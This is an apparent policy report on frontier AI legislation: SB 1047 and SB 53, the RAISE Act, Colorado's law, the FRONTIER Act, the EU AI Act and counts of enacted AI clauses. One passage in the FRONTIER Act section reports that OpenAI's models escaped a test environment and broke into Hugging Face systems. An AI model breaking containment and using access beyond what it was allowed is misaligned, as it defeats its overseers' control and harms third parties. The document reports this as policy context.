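An executive order can't repeal a state law, so much of its effect depends on the courts, and a later president can cancel it. The Chamber of Commerce welcomed the order the day Trump signed it but asked Congress to make the policy permanent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025)).

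### What killed it?

Publicity, a broad coalition, the lack of anything in exchange and an unsuitable vehicle are all plausible explanations. The dates help to separate them.

| Date | Who objected in public | Where the ban stood |
|---|---|---|
| May 13–14, 2025 | Democrats on the House committee; consumer and child safety groups | Two days after publication |
| Around May 22 | Senator Blackburn, at a hearing on deepfakes | Passing the House |
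| June 3 | Representative Greene | On its way to the Senate |
| June 25–27 | Blackburn and Hawley, in a letter to Thune; seventeen Republican governors | Before the Senate parliamentarian |
| June 30 | More than 130 organizations, against the compromise | Hours before the vote |
| November 25 | Attorneys general of 36 states | No text published |

Democrats and consumer groups objected in the first week and lost every vote. The ban's prospects changed only when Republicans objected too. More consumer groups would probably have made no difference, because the Democrats they could influence were already opposed. Opposition from seventeen governors who supported the rest of the bill probably did make a difference. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) likewise attributes the defeat to conservatives, many of whom distrust big technology companies. One of them, the activist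 Mike Davis, said he had texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral.

Publicity brought in these opponents, but publicity alone doesn't remove a clause. The Citigroup swaps clause survived criticism in 2014 because Congress never voted on it separately in the final package. In July 2025, senators could delete the AI ban and still vote for the tax bill. Using a reconciliation bill let the ban's sponsors do without Democratic votes, but it hurt them by giving opponents a separate vote on the clause.

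The defense bill involved no such vote, but it needed Democratic support. The ban failed under both sets of rules, which suggests that the main problem was the proposal itself.

It is harder to say how much a federal standard would have helped. Several opponents made one a condition of their support. Blackburn wanted children's safety and privacy laws first, and a representative of the Center for Democracy and Technology told StateScoop that he might have accepted preemption paired with a substantive federal framework. Others, including Greene, objected that the ban took power from the states, which a federal standard would also have done. The first attempt included no federal standard in return for preemption, and the second had no public text, so neither tested the idea. The 2026 bills that pair preemption with safety duties are a better test.

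The best explanation for the July defeat is that the ban took authority from Republican state officials and gave them nothing they wanted in return, in a Senate where four Republican votes were enough to defeat it. The reason for the December defeat is less clear. Scalise blamed the choice of bill, but a leader who lacked the votes would say the same.

Obscurity helped the ban only during the eleven days between its publication and the House vote, and only with members who hadn't read that part of the bill. The Senate took nearly six more weeks, and most of the Republican opposition formed in that time. Governors and attorneys general are also unusually capable opponents, with lawyers on staff and access to senators. A clause that took no power from them might have stayed obscure until the president signed it.

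## Do narrow bills on frontier AI do better than broad AI bills?

State bills aimed only at the most powerful AI models have done better than broad AI laws. California and New York enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, while Colorado delayed its broad law and then rewrote it before it took effect. In Congress, a narrow bill replaced the broad June 2026 draft in July, and neither had become law by December 5.

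These results favor narrow bills less than they seem to, because sponsors who narrowed a bill usually also reduced its requirements. California's first frontier bill dealt with one subject and covered a handful of companies, but it required a great deal of them, and it failed.

### California: the same governor, a year apart

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and damage above $500 million. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year.

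In August 2024 Wiener accepted several changes Anthropic had asked for. Legislators dropped a new state agency for frontier models and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm happened. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Both chambers passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

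In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's narrowness, saying that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so that objection can't fully explain the veto. The weight of the bill's duties and opposition from large companies probably mattered more.

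| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish it and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees whose work concerns safety risks |
| Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | Cut |
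| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Cut |
| Outside audit | Every year | Cut |
| Identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Yes | Cut |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computation, the largest fine for a first violation would have fallen from $100 million to $1 million. An earlier version of SB 53 also required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in the last weeks of the session.

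This is the cleanest comparison of the pairs because California had the same governor and the same sponsor both times, but other things had changed by 2025. After the veto, Newsom had appointed a group of experts, whose report recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A governor can more easily sign a bill that follows the advice of a group he appointed. The leading developers had also promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 mostly required them to continue what they had begun. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Congress had also just failed to ban state AI laws, so Newsom could present California as the place that was setting the rules.

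Legislators have since returned to auditing, one of the missing pieces. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two AI bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. One, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling covered audits. Neither bill contains a shutdown duty.

### New York: weakened after the vote

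New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, the following year.

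The amendment removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It also limited the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's SB 53 does. Developers must still publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than SB 53 requires. The amendment also added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

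Hochul's stated reason was that the two states should share one standard, so New York's result isn't independent evidence that light frontier laws pass. SB 53 had already shown which duties the industry would tolerate and given Hochul a text to copy. President Trump had also signed the order threatening "onerous" state AI laws a few days before, but Hochul still signed. Other states kept going too, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

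Counting enacted bills would miss what RAISE lost in negotiations, just as text matching can miss a weakened clause. Hochul and the sponsors negotiated in private, much as House and Senate leaders do on a defense bill.

### Colorado: a broad law that never started

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to write impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

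In August 2025, at a special session that Polis had called mainly about the budget, talks on changing Colorado's AI law broke down over how to divide legal responsibility between developers and their customers. Legislators changed only the law's starting date, to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with one that drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law keeps notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions, and it starts in 2027.

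Critics of Colorado's law complained most about the cost to businesses and public bodies that merely use AI. A frontier law doesn't cover hospitals or school districts, so it doesn't draw this opposition. But breadth alone doesn't explain the Colorado law's troubles. It also dealt with discrimination, which divides the parties more than sabotage or biological weapons do, and Trump's order criticized the law by name. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

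### Congress: from 269 pages to nine sections

The 2025 ban on state AI laws had left open whether preemption could pass if Congress offered a national standard in return. On June 4, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had helped write that ban, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

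The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. They would also have had to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that continuously checks whether a developer is controlling catastrophic risk. In exchange, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

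The sponsors added many other measures to this core. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists provisions from several existing bipartisan bills, on subjects such as AI education, fraud and the energy use of data centers. The draft would also have extended through 2035 a law on sharing information about cyber threats. IAPP's *A view from DC* called the draft a grab bag rather than an omnibus, and noted that neither lead sponsor held a leadership post on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which would have to approve most of it.

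PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) explains that even this broad draft left out most businesses that merely use AI, after wider bills had repeatedly failed. The sponsors had avoided Colorado's problem, but the draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

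Much of the criticism concerned the preemption clause. Trahan's office promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call pointed out that the text drew no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress asking for the clause to be removed (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

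The extra measures were meant to win support, but nothing suggests that they softened this opposition. An AI education program matters little to a state legislator who is losing the power to make law.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the frontier portion as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | All those specifically regulating model development, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |
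| Who must hire a verification organization | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Developers with little or no revenue | No duties | Transparency and incident reports, if they train a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Federal power to halt a dangerous model | None | Orders lasting 45 days, then 90, renewable |
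| Whistleblower protection | Included | Cut |
| Agency in charge | The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year authorized | A new under secretary of commerce, with no money attached |
| Workforce, cybersecurity and research measures | Included | Cut |

Each version therefore has gaps that the other doesn't. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on training but sold nothing would have had no obligations under the draft, but under the bill it must report on its models and accidents. A company with $600 million in revenue would have needed a verification organization under the draft, but not under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, estimates that the bill's top tier holds roughly five companies.

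The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that also has no counterpart in the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The secretary could issue a provisional order before a hearing, and the government would bear the burden of proof. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

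A security incident helps explain the tougher terms. Days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a printing date of July 22, and a section on court review and emergency orders takes time to write, so the sponsors may well have drafted that part before the disclosure.

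The sponsors have partly explained the cuts. In the same announcement, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said he wanted a bill "that can actually pass this Congress", and others praised a targeted approach that spares startups. The narrower preemption won over at least one critic, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to a later announcement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

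Neither the announcement nor the summary explains why the sponsors removed the whistleblower protections. The cut is odd, because the bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident through a confidential channel. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, listed the omission among its main complaints. The sponsors may have removed the protections to avoid needing another committee chairman's consent. Trahan's office described the bill as the commerce portions of the draft, and protection against being fired is employment law, which belongs to a different House committee.

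The loss of the funded agency may matter more. The June draft would have raised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's budget from $15 million to as much as $100 million a year. The bill gives the new under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that the office will be unprepared and underpowered as a result.

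Narrowing made the bill easier to introduce but hasn't yet moved it far. The House sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in early September. On September 1, Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take it up (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). Subramanyam wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan revised the text in November. Any bill Congress hasn't passed expires on January 3, 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework.

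The FRONTIER Act conflicts with another narrow bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the day the FRONTIER Act appeared. Their bill would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security would give the orders, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make Commerce the only part of the government that may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress couldn't pass both bills as written without deciding which department is in charge.

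### The Senate, and one company's objections

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September that a draft by Senate negotiators combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. California had given up the duty of care in order to pass SB 53.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought the proposal under negotiation was the most likely vehicle for AI legislation that year but expected it to face difficulties. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns. Newsquawk's later headline, *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), reports that disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished agreement on hold.

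On October 16, Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress, The Next Web reported that month. The bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and it would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

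Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could stop a model and then defend the decision, whereas the court requirement in Anthropic's version would leave the model running until a judge agreed. The two texts have the same subject and cover much the same companies, so this difference isn't one of breadth.

Broader drafts did no better. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act covers subjects from liability to children's safety. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* judged the bill unlikely to advance in that form, though parts of it could return in narrower bills.

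### Europe: frontier duties inside a broad law

The European Union's AI Act is very broad. It bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for these models. The European Parliament added them in June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and its version would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce risks.

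In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Two European developers, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, lobbied on the same side. In December the negotiators agreed to split the duties. All developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data, with exemptions for open-source models. Only developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

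The model duties survived partly because they became narrower, and partly because they were in a bill that nobody wanted to lose. Parliament insisted on them, and European elections were due in June 2024. To block the duties, governments that disliked them would have had to give up the whole act or renegotiate it with a new Parliament. A stand-alone bill on general-purpose models would have been easy for them to block.

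Two years later, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the broad part of the law, the duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

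Timing is a simpler explanation for this than the narrowness of the model duties. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and most of the leading developers had signed the Commission's code of practice. Companies gain little from postponing rules they already follow, whereas the high-risk duties would have reached thousands of firms for the first time.

The same package added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, after a scandal in which users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of such images. The scandal also prompted the US Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act unanimously in January 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill's sole purpose is to let victims sue. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as passed only by the Senate.

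A narrow bill with no recorded opposition in the Senate was waiting in the House while a similar ban became European law as part of a larger package, the Omnibus. Unlike the American bill, the Omnibus had a deadline. It took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

### Weight matters more than width

The cases can be sorted by how many subjects a bill covers and how much it demands.

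| | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models only | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: enacted | SB 1047: vetoed. RAISE as first passed: weakened on signing. FRONTIER Act: pending |
| Many uses or subjects | Colorado's 2026 replacement: enacted | Colorado's 2024 law: replaced before it started. EU AI Act: enacted, high-risk duties postponed. Great American AI Act: never formally introduced |

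Light bills became law whether they were narrow or broad, and heavy bills of both kinds struggled. How heavy a bill was fits these outcomes better than how narrow it was, though the cases are few and someone else might sort them differently. SB 53, for example, is heavy compared with having no law. The list also consists of bills that became famous, and most of the AI bills that states consider each year die without anyone comparing versions.

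Narrow bills are easier for companies to organize against than broad ones, because each covered company has enough at stake to pay for its own lawyers, lobbyists and draft text without having to persuade thousands of others to share the expense. OpenAI, Google and Meta could fight SB 1047 directly, and a disagreement with a single company was apparently enough to hold up the Senate's bill.

Covering only a few companies can also make a deal possible. Anthropic won changes to SB 1047, then endorsed SB 53, which made it hard for other developers to argue that the duties were unworkable. Nobody in Colorado could have offered a similar deal on behalf of every employer, hospital and lender. Definitions also matter in these talks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over terms and scope look small but have often blocked legislation. If a bill has a revenue threshold, its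 level determines whether a company has a reason to oppose the bill.

Narrowing removed parts that safety advocates valued most. SB 53 lost every clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and the FRONTIER Act lost its protection for employees who report dangerous models. But some of the lost clauses came back elsewhere. The June draft started from the state laws and added verification organizations, and the July bill added the power to halt a model. California's weak law may have made a stronger federal proposal easier to write, but the OpenAI escape and the arrival of more capable models did too, so the states' effect can't be separated from theirs.

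The FRONTIER Act would also close the route that produced it, because it forbids states to add duties on the three subjects it covers. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for this ban. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, for instance as compelled speech, the state laws would stay preempted and nothing would replace them. Adding one sentence to tie the preemption to the duties would fix this.

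## Which kinds of technical clause survive, and do they work after enactment?

Most of the AI text that Congress has enacted directs a federal agency to study, plan or coordinate something, and little of it binds a company. This may be because demanding clauses fail more often or because members propose fewer of them. The available counts only partly distinguish these explanations.

### Counting enacted AI text

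The most complete count comes from AGORA, Georgetown's database of AI laws. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) examines the database's 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. About three-quarters (111) came from annual defense acts, and the other 36 came from 19 laws, some mainly about other subjects, such as energy conservation or airport operations. The fiscal 2026 defense act then added 37 AI sections, a quarter as many as Congress had enacted in the previous five years.

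A document in AGORA is either a whole law or a distinct AI portion of a longer one, so one section of a defense act counts as much as a complete statute. This probably inflates the defense share, which doesn't measure length or importance. The database also leaves out general laws, such as civil rights law, even where they apply to AI. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, a text counts as enacted once it has final approval, even if no one has carried it out.

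AGORA has a label for texts that apply mainly to the government and applies it to sections 1533 and 1535 of the 2026 act, but Narayanan and Rathinam don't report how many texts carry it. The documentation says that a column named for the public sector marks texts that apply to the private sector, so anyone counting from the raw data should check a sample by hand.

The best published evidence on who is bound comes from the methods the clauses use. In the second part of the analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory reports that most of the 147 texts order studies or assessments, support AI work, bring people together or call for further guidance. Few set performance requirements, start pilot programs or create institutions. The Observatory left out AGORA's category for compliance incentives, such as fines and subsidies, because they rarely appeared in the texts. Laws that bind companies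 usually carry penalties, so this is good indirect evidence that few of the 147 texts bind companies.

The tags depend on human judgment. For *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators tag the same 21 documents. Agreement averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.43 for the least reliable tag. The broad pattern is therefore sound, but small differences between two kinds of clause mean little.

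Few AI bills pass under their own names. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a scan of official records for 82,967 bills introduced since 2015. Of the 558 with AI titles, 14 (2.5 percent) became law, which is close to the rate at which bills in general pass alone. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted any bill containing the term "artificial intelligence" and found hundreds introduced since 2017 and fewer than 30 enacted by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were AI provisions in spending or defense laws. Both counts of enacted bills are far below AGORA's 147 because one defense act can hold dozens of AI sections.

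None of these sources gives an enactment rate for each kind of clause, but they suggest that clauses with light requirements outnumber those with heavy ones even before negotiators make cuts. The research service notes that much of the AI legislation proposed since 2023 relied on voluntary guidelines or on companies reporting their own evaluations. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents. For nearly all of the 24 risks they tracked, fewer than half of the documents mentioning the risk described detailed measures against it. A language model classified the documents after a trial on six, so the exact shares are uncertain.

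### Nine kinds of clause

The table combines AGORA's counts with what happened to particular AI clauses. The ratings in the third column are rough judgments because nobody has counted the failures.

| Kind of clause | AI examples | Chance of enactment | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Definition of AI enacted in the 2021 defense act; definition of artificial general intelligence cut from section 1535 | Good for familiar terms, doubtful for contested ones | Weak: a few cases |
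| Studies and reports | Among the most common kinds in AGORA | High | Moderate: many successes, failures uncounted |
| Committees | Steering committee and two other Pentagon teams, in the fiscal 2026 defense act | High if existing officials fill the seats | Moderate |
| Pilot programs | Several in the 2025 and 2026 defense acts | Fairly good | Weak: AGORA finds few, but perhaps few were proposed |
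| Standards work | NIST's risk framework; Pentagon security policies | High if voluntary or internal to government | Moderate |
| Conditions on government purchasing | Security requirements and a ban on DeepSeek, in the fiscal 2026 defense act | Good | Weak: few cases, all about national security |
| Duties on private firms | Investment limits enacted after three failures; GAIN AI Act dropped | Low | Moderate: few cases, but AGORA's counts agree |
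| New enforcement powers | Treasury's powers over investments enacted; power to halt a dangerous model pending | Low | Weak: very few attempts |
| New spending | Small sums for existing programs enacted; permanent research resource left out | Good for small sums, low for large ones | Weak |

GovWin IQ lists 20 AI sections in the 2026 defense act that are of interest to contractors. By main task, four order standards or policies, three create a team or committee, three start pilots, three restrict what agencies may buy, and two order a strategy or an intelligence estimate. The other five set up research, training and similar programs. Several could fit another category. For example, the team created by section 1533 exists mainly to write standards. The two draft provisions that GovWin IQ lists as dropped would both have required the Pentagon to produce working AI systems, which is harder than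 writing a policy.

Definitions can determine how much a clause does. Section 1535 defines "innovation ecosystem" but not artificial general intelligence. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The assessment team could therefore meet its duty without examining them.

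Purchasing conditions reach companies indirectly. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and connected firms, and barred contractors from using such AI on Pentagon contracts. The defense secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Section 1513 gives the department more discretion over security requirements, but it must weigh their security benefit against the cost of slowing AI development. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins", so the Pentagon may well write weak requirements.

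The investment limits are the main example of a clause that imposes a duty on firms across the market. They let the Treasury prohibit some investments and require notice of others. They are also the clearest recent example of a new enforcement power because, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the penalties include fines and forced sales of unlawful investments.

The wording of a spending clause determines whether the money is guaranteed. Tech Policy Press's January 2026 roundup described a spending package with at least $55 million for NIST's work on measuring AI and up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The "at least" wording guarantees the measurement work $55 million, but "up to" would allow spending nothing on the Center. The package also included $30 million for a pilot of the national AI research resource, but funding a pilot year by year leaves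 the resource's future uncertain.

### What happens after a law passes

Congress often ends, restructures or changes the funding of federal domestic programs, although many scholars once thought that federal programs almost never die. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found this by tracking the federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003, which numbered 2,059 according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress was most likely to end, cut or transform a program when its own partisan makeup differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created the program. For instance, program deaths jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration.

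In a 2008 article, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan modeled how long landmark laws lasted before Congress amended them. They found that the politics at the time of passage mattered, as did the politics that followed. An amendment can strengthen a law, so a law that was amended early did not necessarily fail.

Both studies suggest that a clause's supporters should watch the next change of party control, which for the 2025 laws comes in January 2027. This evidence applies only loosely to reporting duties, because Berry and colleagues studied programs, and a duty to write a report may be too small for a new majority to bother repealing. Reforms can also erode without repeal, the political scientist Eric Patashnik explains in an interview with the Niskanen Center, as the coalition that passed them loses power and organized opponents keep working against them.

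Small clauses can also stop working without any opposition, because some of them expire. When an authorization of appropriations expires, Congress can still fund the program, and it often does. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion in 2024 for activities whose authorizations had expired. But when a legal power or protection expires, nobody can use it until Congress renews it.

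Other clauses never get the money or staff to start. Congress may authorize a program and then appropriate nothing for it, or assign a task to officials who must fit it into their existing work. Section 224 of the 2026 act allows the Pentagon to set up AI research institutes but does not require it to.

Congress also sets many report deadlines with no penalty for missing them. The assessment of global catastrophic risks ordered by the 2023 defense act came out about ten months late. Members can respond to delays with letters, hearings and threats to cut funding, but only if someone is tracking the deadline.

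An audit shows how this happens at the Pentagon. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon adopted a plan for the responsible use of AI in 2022, and 29 of its 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. Its working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

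The Pentagon set itself these tasks, so the audit doesn't measure how well the Pentagon obeys Congress. But the division belongs to the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the assessment team under section 1533 and the task force on AI test environments under section 1534. The team must finish its assessment framework by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028, by which time companies will have released many new models.

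### Did the Pentagon set up its AI Futures Steering Committee?

The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon met the April 1, 2026, deadline for the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met. The department may have met the deadline without announcing it, because the act doesn't require it to tell Congress or the public that the committee has started. Section 1533, by contrast, requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of major milestones, including the creation of the assessment team.

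On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a briefing for congressional staff within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

The law gives committee seats to the holders of thirteen named posts, including the second-ranking officers of the military services (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). Their rank gives the committee authority, but they have little spare time, and Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members will send subordinates, who could write an adequate report but leave the hard disagreements for later. The committee must meet at least every three months, so it might meet only three or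 four times before the report is due.

The department has also reorganized. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on November 24 that experts wanted the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish the kind of information its predecessor published. The law gives the head of the old office a seat on the committee, so the renaming may add to the uncertainty over who is doing the work.

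The steering committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. It must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Readers can then check it for the measurable spending goals that the law requires, and for the required assessment of whether humans can override advanced AI. Republicans controlled the congressional committees that negotiated the clause, but Democrats will control those that receive the report. The steering committee has no further report to deliver in the eleven months before it expires at the end of 2027. If Congress doesn't ask about its work during that time, it could easily do nothing more than hold its quarterly meetings.

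### A protection that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives companies legal protection when they share information about cyber threats with federal agencies, but doesn't require them to share anything. Privacy advocates fought it because the information can include customers' personal data, which they feared agencies would use for surveillance without a warrant.

The Senate passed the bill in October 2015, and negotiators put an updated version into the omnibus spending act that December. *Oil, Cider, Slavery, Sledding* (Berenson, 2015) listed the measure among the surprising contents of the act, which also lifted a ban on oil exports and urged the Capitol police to allow sledding. Members who objected to the measure on privacy grounds could now vote against it only by voting against $1.1 trillion in government funding.

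The act expired at the end of September 2025, after the ten years Congress had given it. It remained lapsed during the government shutdown that followed, until the stopgap spending law that ended the shutdown extended it to January 30, 2026. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left a longer renewal out of the 2026 defense act, along with renewals of a cybersecurity grant program for states and of the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems.

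Supporters then looked to the AI bills. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have extended the information-sharing law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act omits that extension, so supporters lost this route to a long renewal too.

Stopgap bills suit short extensions because they keep existing arrangements going. Leaders can add another few months without reopening the argument over privacy, while a ten-year renewal invites people to ask for changes. But short extensions leave companies unsure whether the protection will still apply when they next find an attack. A safe harbor for sharing information about AI accidents would face the same problem if Congress gave it an expiry date.

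### When easy clauses matter, and when they fail

The clauses that pass most easily tend to require the least of private firms. AGORA's counts and the defense acts both fit this pattern, but there are several exceptions.

Some demanding clauses do pass, such as the investment limits and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty on platforms to remove certain deepfakes. Public support for dealing with China or protecting victims of sexual abuse can apparently outweigh the cost to firms.

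Clauses that impose no duties on companies can also fail. The renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would have imposed none, but it was left out of the 2026 defense act.

An undemanding clause can also become more demanding later. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered companies a legal defense if they followed NIST's voluntary risk framework, which would have given them a strong reason to treat the framework as a rule. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, but other legislatures can still cite the framework in their own laws. The assessment standards the Pentagon must finish by June 2027 could have a similar influence if other buyers adopt them.

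## How should AI catastrophic-risk measures be packaged?

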